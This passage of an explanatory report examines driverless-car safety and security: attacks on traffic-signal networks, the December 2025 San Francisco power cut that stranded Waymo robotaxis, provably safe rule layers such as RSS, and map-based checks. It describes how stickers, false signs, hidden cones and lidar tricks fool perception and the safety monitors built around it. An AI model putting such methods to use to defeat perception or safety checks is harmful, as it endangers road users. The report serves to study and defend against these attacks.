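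Some attacks would work without control of the signal. Many signals adjust their timing to sensors that count waiting cars, and Ghena and colleagues cite earlier research in which false sensor data changed the lights. The security company IOActive (2014) had also reported flaws that could keep some lights red, or lengthen and shorten their greens. Connected signals, which use position and speed messages from passing cars, could have a similar weakness. A false message might hold a green for a queue that doesn't exist while real traffic waits on the other road. The malfunction unit would not react, because every combination of lights would be permitted. Checking that the message came from a registered vehicle would not be enough, since the attacker might own one, so the signal would also have to compare the message with its own sensor data.

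Fixing these weaknesses depends on many separate owners. The maker of the Michigan controllers had already patched one flaw, but the agency was running older software, and the researchers could also change the lights in a way the patch did not prevent. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (August 2014) alerted transport departments to the study and pointed them to known ways of protecting their networks, but it was only advice, and each agency still had to do the work. The Michigan results are now twelve years old and come from one network, so they show what kind of attack is possible but are weak evidence of how exposed a particular city is today.

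### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage was an unplanned test of how a robotaxi fleet handles failed signals.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment.

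The check makes sense for a single car. Glare or a failed lamp may make a working signal look dark to the camera, and crossing traffic may then have a green light and not stop. A person looking at the car's video can help determine whether the signal is working, and the car usually loses little time.

On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), that its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. The company blamed the scale of the outage and its cars' caution. Nightfall at about the same time may have contributed, because an unlit signal is harder to see in the dark.

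Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but some of its cars were still on the streets, and the city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo had let passengers finish their trips, and cars on their way to a depot or parking space may have had to cross the same dark junctions.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that the regulator counts as stoppages, an average of nearly two per car. A stoppage lasts at least two minutes, and the car cannot proceed without outside help. The county transport authority, SFCTA, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

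Waymo says that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three quarters of those signals without a two-minute wait. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to collect or move the car in at least 63 cases, including some where it was parked out of the way.

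It is still unclear how long the cars blocked traffic. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, but Waymo declined to give the durations at a city hearing in March 2026. It had earlier tried to withhold even the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but disclosed it three weeks later.

### Delays to ambulances, fire crews and buses

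*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of the delays lasted 41 minutes.

Three incidents directly affected the fire department. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes SB 1246 allows before fines. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At the substation itself, firefighters had to move a third Waymo car at about 2:20 pm to make room for more crews. The 5 pm backlog cannot explain this last incident, which happened hours before the surge in requests. The head of the city's emergency department told the March hearing that problems with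 the cars had begun almost immediately.

Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo said the same surge in requests had slowed its hotline, so both the cars and the people trying to move them waited for help.

SFMTA acknowledged it could not fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. The agency also thought its records missed many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

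### When every car asks for help at once

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a cautious rule more or less as Waymo intended, but the rule depended on somebody being free to answer.

That assumption is reasonable when cars get confused for unrelated reasons. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, about eight will need it at any moment, and a team of 20 will almost always be big enough. A power cut breaks the assumption because it confuses many cars at once, just as an object that neither camera nor lidar can detect removes the benefit of having two sensors.

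An example with assumed numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars are in the blacked-out area and each moving car reaches a dark signal every ten minutes. Twenty remote assistants are available, and each request takes one of them a minute, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute.

If the cars ask for help at 20% of dark signals, they make 16 requests a minute and the team keeps up. If they are a little less certain and ask at 30%, they make 24 requests a minute, so the team falls behind by four requests a minute and cars begin to queue at the junctions.

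The queue stops growing only when so many cars are standing still that the rest make no more than 20 requests a minute. If *N* is the number of cars, *W* the number stopped for help and *p* the share of dark signals at which a car asks, this happens when

(*N* − *W*) × *p* / 10 = 20.

With 800 cars and *p* = 0.3, *W* is about 133. Each of those cars waits nearly seven minutes for its answer.

| Cars in the area | Dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped once the queue is steady | Time stopped per request |
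|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20% | 16 | 16 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 30% | 24 | 133 | 7 minutes |
| 800 | 100% | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 1,600 | 20% | 32 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The third row is a hard-fail rule, under which a car never crosses a dark signal without permission, and it would strand three quarters of the fleet. The last row uses the same rule as the first, but 600 cars are again stopped, three eighths of the total, because the company doubled its fleet without hiring anyone. A company could therefore test its rule on a small fleet, find no problem, and still have many cars stranded once the fleet grows.

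The real situation was probably worse than this model in one respect, because a car that had its answer might still be unable to move. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith suggested that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

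Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company would not tell the hearing its ratio of cars to assistants. A bigger team would help only if it could reach the cars, and *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, not lost connections.

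### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a manager as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. In the example above, this would bring *p* close to zero. The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals, so it can react sooner.

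The regional marking is a better fix than making cars less cautious, because it gives them evidence from a source other than their cameras that the lights are off. But some signals inside a marked region may still have power, and a car that fails to detect one will be more likely to treat it as dark.

California's regulators focused on how companies respond. The California Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The department can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing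 oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline delays. The order to leave an area is less certain to work in a similar crisis, since a car that is waiting for help or stuck behind another robotaxi may be unable to leave. The requirement in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* for a backup communications network and a plan for lost connections is more relevant to the bottleneck. The department's announcement also mentions permits and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff per car.

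San Francisco's SFMTA had asked for more, namely emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and joint exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. The CPUC has moved more slowly than the DMV. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on power cuts.

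Two later accidents in San Francisco had other causes, so marking a power cut would not have prevented them. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and Waymo paused its service again, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

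### How much of this an attacker could repeat

Someone who broke into a signal network like Michigan's could disable many junctions at once without knowing anything about the cars. The disruption would last because a technician would have to go to each junction.

However, the cars might handle a tripped signal better than they handled the power cut, because it flashes instead of going dark. Flashing red has a clear legal meaning, so a car has less need to request confirmation. Red lights in every direction could be more disruptive. Human drivers would eventually decide that the lights were broken and edge across, but a robotaxi that always obeys a red light would wait until its software or a remote assistant identified the fault.

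Tampering with signals would reproduce only part of what went wrong in December. Mobile networks and Waymo's own buildings would still have power, and the fire department would not have the added work of freeing people from lifts and responding to building alarms. Only an attack on the electricity supply could cause those problems too, and that would be a far more serious crime with much worse effects than stranded taxis. Disabling a single junction would produce too few requests to overload the remote staff, and the company could send its cars another way.

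The queue for remote help is also vulnerable to attacks that don't involve traffic lights. One person with cones cannot fill it, but a group like Safe Street Rebel might by acting in many places at once. Requests about failed traffic lights trigger the alert that Waymo described to the regulator, so a surge of requests about cones would need a separate alert.

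## A proved set of driving rules around an unproved driver

A neural network that can drive a car is too complicated for anyone to prove that it will never do something dangerous. In 2024 David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, suggested in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that a network could drive while a much simpler program checks each action against formal driving rules and blocks any that would break them. The proof would be about the simpler program instead of the network. The network might still drive badly, but only inside a "provably safe box".

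The proof would come from formal verification, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Manheim would start with the core of the car's operating system, where engineers can already rule out some kinds of software crash. The next step is to estimate how often the sensors fail, much as engineers do for other hardware. The driving rules are the top layer. If every layer holds, the company has a limit on how often its car will cause an accident. But Manheim leaves deliberate attacks out of the sensor estimate and discusses them separately, so the limit does not cover a car under a roadside attack.

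### The safe following distance

Manheim chose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for the driving rules. RSS comes from Mobileye, which made the camera system that McAfee fooled with tape. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that test drives could never establish that a car was safe enough. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

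Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. Under its five rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where it cannot see well and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a gap large enough for the car to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The smallest safe gap is

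*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *d*, the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the lead car;
- *v*, the following car's speed, and *u*, the lead car's speed;
- *ρ* (rho), the time the following car takes to respond;
- *a*, the most that the following car might accelerate during that time;
- *b*, the least braking that the following car will then apply;
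- *B*, the hardest braking that it expects from the lead car.

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the lead car's braking distance, because the lead car also moves forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 3 m/s², the following car's braking 4 m/s² and the lead car's braking 8 m/s². The required gap is

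10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the car must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is that when the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the car to stop in time if it brakes as the formula assumes, which the rule requires. The car therefore either restores the gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and, separately, for cars meeting head-on.

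The proof doesn't determine the values in the formula. A higher *B* allows for harder braking by the lead car but lengthens the gap. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose reasonable values.

### When perception gives the rule a false object

The formula uses whatever speeds and distances the perception system outputs. In the table, the car always travels at 20 m/s and only the perception output varies. In the head-on case, both cars brake at 4 m/s².

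| What perception reports | Required gap |
|---|---|
| A car ahead travelling at 20 m/s | 43 metres |
| A stationary obstacle | 68 metres |
| A car approaching head-on at 20 m/s | 136 metres |
| Nothing | None |

Suppose an attacker makes the car detect a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead on an empty road. The gap is 18 metres shorter than the rule requires, so the rule makes the car brake. To stop before the obstacle, it has to brake at about 5 m/s², harder than the rule's minimum. The halt attack therefore succeeds even though the software does exactly what its designers proved it would do.

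If perception misses a real car, the formula has no lead car as input, so the rule never takes effect. A misjudged speed can also be dangerous. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s but perception estimates 20, the rule requires a gap of 43 metres when the car needs 62.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss both kinds of mistake, which they call misses and ghosts. They propose building three sensing systems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system's chance of a dangerous miss in an hour is at most *p*, and the same limit applies to ghosts. The chance that the combined system makes either mistake is then at most 6*cp*², where *c* allows for systems failing together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If *p* is one in 100,000 and *c* is 1, that limit is six in ten billion. Engineers could then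 test each system for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion.

This calculation is reasonable for fog or stray reflections, which affect different sensors in different ways, but not for an object designed to fool two sensors at once. If whatever fools one system always fools another, *c* rises to 100,000 and the limit becomes six in 100,000, which is no better than relying on a single system. Majority voting could even make things worse. Cao and colleagues hid a cone from both camera and lidar, which would outvote a radar that detected it.

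### What the proof covers

Manheim's essay originally claimed that if everyone followed the rules, cars using RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, objected that this was plainly false. A car with perfect sensors can still crash if the road is more slippery than its software assumes, or if the software misunderstands the road layout. Habryka at first thought RSS ignored pedestrians, then accepted that the paper covered them but said it assumed they followed the rules too. He thought the proof was valid for a very simplified world, and that the hard part was showing it applied to the real one.

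Manheim replied that slippery roads were a matter for ordinary engineering analysis. The paper also requires a car to be able to respond in time to stay half a metre from a pedestrian. But Manheim conceded the main point, changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, and added exceptions for events such as a pedestrian jumping into the road.

Habryka was right about the original wording, and the RSS paper supports the correction. It says that no one can guarantee a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. The paper claims only that a car following its rules will not be responsible for an accident. Responsibility can also be unclear, for example when the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind may then hit that vehicle without either of the two colliding cars being clearly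 at fault.

Changing "have" to "cause" excludes many roadside attacks from the guarantee. Manheim pointed out that nobody blames a human driver for a crash after someone removes a stop sign. Another commenter replied that a good driver might recognise a dangerous junction even without the sign. A robotaxi could also check its map, so it seems fair to expect more from it than from a driver who has never seen the street.

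Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that engineers could supply the failure estimate that Manheim's proposal needs. They can measure how often brakes fail, but a perception system must also detect when its own output is unreliable. That is manageable in conditions like those it was trained on, but in new conditions the system must first detect that they are new, and Dietterich thought it impossible to guarantee that it would. Predicting what dogs, toddlers and riders of new kinds of scooter will do raises the same difficulty. Dietterich concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where anything might appear.

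Dietterich suggested speaking of provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning safe as long as a stated list of assumptions holds. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they shortened the list. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to the essay's title, which is now more accurate. Such a list would also be useful for security, because an attacker might try to break any assumption on it.

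### Can a car drive well inside the box?

Another commenter thought that the checking program would either block so many actions that the car could not drive well or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal but did not think it was unsolvable. Most of RSS consists of limiting the car's speed and checking a few distances, which a simple program can do.

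*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) puts a verified safety layer around a learned driver in a simulator. The layer uses ordinary geometry to group lidar points into obstacles, without recognising what the obstacles are. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the lidar and the software. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed. This limit on detection sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

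An earlier version of the layer could only command a full stop, and it did not distinguish the car's own lane from the next one. The new version takes lane positions from the learned driver, brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, and only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane. The researchers made the learned driver miss every obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. They ran each test ten times.

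| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With the earlier safety layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With the new safety layer | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The earlier layer's results support the commenter's worry, since it prevented every crash but usually stopped the car for an obstacle that wasn't in the way. The new layer's results show that better information can prevent many of these unnecessary stops, but its successful trips still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected driver. With either layer, the car could not complete a route with an obstacle in the lane, because the researchers ended each run when it stopped. In a different simulator, they had the safety layer send the missed obstacle's location to the planner so that it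 could try to find a way around. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

These guarantees also assume that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. The layer would probably detect Cao and colleagues' cone if the cone was tall enough, because the layer doesn't need to recognise it as a cone. A mirror that diverts the lidar's pulses would break the first assumption, and a pedestrian stepping into the road would break the second.

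The new layer also needs correct lane positions. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car with the wrong lane positions is in danger anyway. But a passer-by can tamper with lane positions more easily than with brakes, as Keen Lab showed by creating a false lane with a few stickers. Bansal and colleagues' analysis shows that the new layer can be riskier than the earlier one when the learned driver gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Suppose a lane error alone causes a failure 20% of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 50% of the time, and the lane error misleads the new layer half the time. The risk of failure is then 20% with the earlier layer, 40% with the new one and 60% with neither.

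### Allowing for perception errors

Another approach gives the checking program a range of possibilities instead of a single measurement. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains this with a faulty speedometer. If you know it is never wrong by more than 5 mph, you can avoid speeding by keeping its reading 5 mph below the speed limit. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a bound on a perception system's errors a perception contract.

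A contract of this kind gives the range of readings that perception might produce in a given true situation. A moving car needs the reverse, which is the range of true situations that could have produced its reading. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a second network to estimate this range. The car then acts on the most dangerous situation in it. In the RSS example, suppose perception reports a lead car 50 metres away and the true distance could be from 40 to 60 metres. The car would act as if the gap were 40 metres and brake, although the reported gap is safe.

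The researchers tested this on simulated cars following other traffic in varied weather. The uncorrected system behaved unsafely in 45 cases. The correction prevented this in 33 of them, and trips in the corrected cases took only 2.8% longer on average. It failed in the other 12 because the estimated range did not always contain the true situation.

This result is promising for fog and rain, and the car loses little time. But the ranges come from data, so they are not proven, and Miao and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. An attacker could try to push the true situation outside the range, which would cause the same kind of failure as in those 12 cases. Making the scene more ambiguous might also widen the range and cause needless braking.

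*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) notes that many earlier studies of driving decisions assumed perfect perception. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) instead treats perception errors as random and reserves fixed, predictable behaviour for parts simple enough to trust, such as the checks that determine whether the vehicle brakes. Treating errors as random makes sense for accidents but not for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can cause the same error at the same junction every day.

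Other researchers check the learned driver's reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for models that generate a written explanation of a manoeuvre before producing a path. The monitor looks for mismatches between the two, so it could catch a planned path that continues when the explanation calls for a stop. It would be less useful against the signs in the CHAI experiments, because a false sign that leads the model to classify the road as clear may result in a matching explanation and path.

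*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that formal verification of whole end-to-end driving systems is much less developed than ordinary performance testing. It predicts that practical systems will need separate checks while they drive. Waymo and NVIDIA already use such checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still "hallucinate", or produce false output. Waymo (2026) calls its separate checking layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars, but the layer itself uses AI and is not the simple, provable program that Manheim proposed. The conventional safety software that NVIDIA runs beside its learned driver looks closer to Manheim's proposal, although conventional software is not necessarily verified.

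Verified software is becoming easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI wrote a program and a proof of its correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Further progress would make Manheim's checking program easier to build, but a proof about the program cannot show that the obstacle in its input is real.

### Needless stops and the car behind

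Manheim writes that attacks which make a car pull over unnecessarily, or cause other nuisances, are unfortunate but "not safety issues". This is fair if the car slows gently and parks at the kerb, but wrong if it brakes hard in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a ghost, an object the car detects that isn't there, can be dangerous at high speed if another car is following.

Whether needless braking causes a rear-end collision depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a robotaxi and a human driver behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s when the robotaxi brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The human takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 8 m/s², the human needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid hitting it. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², 9 metres is enough. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 20 metres and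 would avoid a collision only if the robotaxi braked at the lower rate.

RSS would hold the human responsible for the first crash, because the human was following too closely. The robotaxi could follow its proved rules, cause no accident as RSS defines it, and still injure its passenger by stopping for a phantom obstacle. Limiting how hard a car brakes for a doubtful obstacle would make the attack less dangerous, but would lengthen the stopping distance if the obstacle were real. Even a gentle stop can hold up an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

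### Whether existing law is enough

Manheim also argues that existing law can deal with attackers. Someone who deliberately causes a crash could face an attempted murder charge, even if each step of the attack was otherwise legal. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate harm, so the attacker would pay for the damage personally.

This account is reasonable for a serious crash attack with a known culprit. But an attempted murder charge requires proof that the attacker meant to kill, and somebody who put up a false sign could call it a prank. The insurance argument may hurt victims, because an uninsured attacker may have no money to pay them. The law looks even weaker against halt attacks. In Denver, prosecutors declined to charge the man who trapped Waymo's cars, partly because they saw no damage.

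Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who supports provably safe AI, was also less confident in punishment, because it does not deter people the police cannot trace. Someone who projects a picture for half a second may leave no evidence at the scene. Omohundro listed ten ways criminals might profit from controlling driverless cars, including contract killing, extortion, insurance fraud, stealing deliveries and blocking roads for money. He wanted manufacturers to publish safety proofs that a computer could check, covering everything from the software to the car's place in society.

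Manheim thought RSS already ruled out some of these crimes but not others. A car carrying explosives, for example, might obey every driving rule, so the police would need other ways to find it. For cars that criminals had taken over, Manheim suggested checking the hardware and software and preventing a car from starting if it failed. This check could stop a hacker who had replaced the driving software, but not a roadside attacker, because the car's hardware and software would still be genuine.

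## Hard stops on roads the car has mapped

A proved rule is only as reliable as the perception output it uses. On a known road segment, the car also has a stored map, which stickers cannot change. Fixed rules could therefore give a stronger defence if they took signs, speed limits and lanes from the map instead of from perception.

No source seems to state this proposal in full, though several contain parts of it. Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* constrains a machine-learned driving system with fixed rules and discusses hidden stop signs, but none of its rules relies on a map. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of altered signs, recommends detailed maps as a defence but does not test them. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, suggested in *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2014) that they should not have to obey a new sign until it is in an official database.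 An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2019) proposed confining driverless cars to specially marked and mapped roads.

Combined with research on lane checks and roadside transmitters, these ideas give five possible rules:

- Obey a sign in the map even if the car does not see it.
- Never exceed the speed limit in the map.
- Stop when the scene contradicts the map.
- Refuse to drive on listed road segments.
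- Accept only authenticated messages from infrastructure.

### Obeying a stop sign the car cannot see

Under this rule, the planner treats every stop sign in the map as a place where the car must stop, whatever the cameras detect.

The case for the rule is strongest where other defences fail. *The Fluorescent Veil* describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp to change how networks read real signs. In dim light the attack hid signs from two detectors more than 80% of the time, though in brighter light the rate fell below 32%. The paper also tested five common defences against misreading. None cut the attack's success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, and one left every network reading fewer than 60% of normal signs correctly. The paper suggests using maps because signs rarely move and the ink cannot affect a stored record, but says cars would still need sensors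 for unexpected conditions and late map updates.

A car can combine the two sources by obeying whichever is more restrictive. For a stop sign, this gives four cases.

| Sign in the map? | Sign detected? | What the car does | Innocent explanation | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops | An ordinary junction | None |
| Yes | No | Stops | A lorry blocks the view, or the city has removed the sign | Someone hid the sign, with no effect |
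| No | Yes | Stops | A new or temporary sign | Someone planted a false sign, and the car halts |
| No | No | Drives on | No sign exists | Someone hid a sign newer than the map, and the car runs it |

Hiding a mapped sign no longer achieves anything. The drawback is minor, since the car makes a short, needless stop at a junction if the city has removed the sign. Planting a false sign works as well as before, as with the stop-sign T-shirt in the OECD's database. An attacker who wants a crash can therefore only make the car stop, which was already the easier attack against cars that remember signs from earlier in the trip.

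Templeton's database would deal with false signs too. No sign would have legal effect, at least for robots, until a road crew had entered it, which the crew could do with a smartphone. A car could then lawfully ignore the T-shirt. But human drivers on the crossing road would not know whether a real new sign was in the database, and they would expect the car to stop. A crew that put up a stop sign after a crash and forgot to log it could cause another crash. Templeton thought the law might be unnecessary, because software was already becoming very good at reading signs. Attacks on sign-reading networks have strengthened the security argument for a database since 2014.

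An attack on the car's positioning software could also bypass the rule, because the car might look up the signs for the wrong road.

### Capping the speed

A speed cap works similarly. The camera may lower the car's speed limit below the one in the map but never raise it above that. When McAfee's tape made a Tesla display a 35 mph limit as 85 mph, a car with this rule would have kept to 35.

The cap does not protect against a false low limit, such as the pictures that made two production systems display 5 km/h. On a freeway, a car that slowed to that speed would be nearly as dangerous to the traffic behind it as one that had stopped. Engineers could program the car to ignore implausible drops, but an attacker could then choose a believable one, and the car could also ignore a genuine large drop at roadworks.

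Determining the speed limit is hard even when nobody has tampered with the signs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which tells human drivers the limit. The system may use road signs, map data or both. According to HERE's *Get ahead with ISA*, several customers found that they could reach the required accuracy of 90% only by using a camera and a map together. HERE sells maps, so it has an interest in that finding, but the difficulty it describes on Dutch motorways is real. The limit there was 120 km/h for a long time. The government raised it to 130 on some motorways and then cut it to 100, with a higher limit after a certain time of day. Drivers struggle to read that higher limit on the signs.

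A map can store those hours, so the car doesn't have to read small print at speed. But if the map still had the old limit of 130 and someone hid the new sign, the car could drive at 130. An accuracy of 90% is tolerable only because a human driver can overrule the system. If a car stopped whenever its camera and map disagreed about the limit, even a far lower error rate would strand it often.

### Stopping when the scene contradicts the map

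This rule depends more than the other four hard-fail rules on how well the car compares the map with the road. The car checks the lanes and signs it detects against those on its map and stops if they differ by more than a set amount.

Several of the researchers behind the Dirty Road Patch tested a check of this kind for ordinary cars, which lack a robotaxi's detailed map and precise positioning. Sato, Wang and colleagues, in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (2024), called their system LaneGuard. It takes the planned route from Google Maps or OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and smooths it into a curve. Public maps usually give only the middle of the road, so LaneGuard slides the curve sideways until it passes through the car. It then measures the area between that curve and the centre of the lane that the camera detects:

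*δ* = ∫₀ᴰ |*R*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)| d*x*,

where *R* is the shifted route, *L* the detected lane centre, *x* the distance ahead and *D* the distance over which the system compares them, here 20 metres.

*δ* averaged about 30 square metres in normal driving and about 140 under attack, equivalent to gaps of 1.5 and seven metres along the whole stretch. The researchers set the alarm to trigger at about 90 square metres. LaneGuard detected 89% of 80 simulated attacks based on real drives. It also raised false alarms 12% of the time in 11,558 recordings of ordinary driving.

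Some false alarms occurred because the system matched the car to the wrong point on the road, so the map's bend began too early. Others occurred because the car was pointing slightly away from the road's direction. Averaging over several camera frames did not help, probably because neighbouring frames shared the same error. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, a hard stop would be unusable on the roads in the recordings. On a real highway, the system raised no false alarms and missed almost none of the simulated attacks, so a car could perhaps use it there as a warning. The alarm level corresponds to an average gap of 4.5 metres, more than the width of a lane, so an attack that bent the detected lane more gently might stay below it.

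A robotaxi can set a much tighter limit, and it may not need the check. Sato and colleagues point out that Apollo and Autoware take lane lines from the map instead of detecting them on the road, so there is no lane detector for a dirty-looking patch to fool. However, this design also leaves the car unable to detect when someone has repainted the road.

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) describes a system that checks lanes without a map. Software straightens the picture of each detected line, and a small neural network classifies the line as real or fake. The system caught about 98% of attacks that used a patch. Against attacks that could slightly change every pixel, it caught 96%, or 90% when the attacker also targeted the checking network. It wrongly rejected 4% to 5% of real lines. When the researchers tuned it to reject only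 1%, it missed nearly half of the attacks that changed every pixel and targeted both networks. The tests all used stored highway pictures, so they don't show whether the system is better than LaneGuard, but it has the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

A map that the car builds as it drives is a poor substitute for a stored one, because the same attack can corrupt it. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* found that networks which build such maps tend to predict roads with matching left and right sides, which an attacker can exploit where the real road is asymmetric. The attacks worked on a test vehicle, and retraining the networks on asymmetric roads made them more robust. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that attacks on a single point can fail because an untouched boundary elsewhere preserves the road's shape, and it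 presents an attack that targets two points at once and is invisible to people.

Even with a perfect map, an attacker can trigger the rule on purpose. Suppose someone hides a mapped stop sign. A car that obeys the map pauses at the junction and drives on, but one that stops whenever what it sees contradicts the map stays there until somebody releases it. Stickers that might once have caused a crash now strand the car, and the attacker no longer needs a finely computed pattern, since covering the sign with a bin bag would also work.

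### Refusing listed roads

A company can also keep a list of segments its cars must not enter, for example because of flooding, roadworks or repeated mismatches. The route planner leaves them out, so the car usually avoids the problem without stopping in traffic. Waymo excluded some roads in 2026 after accidental failures.

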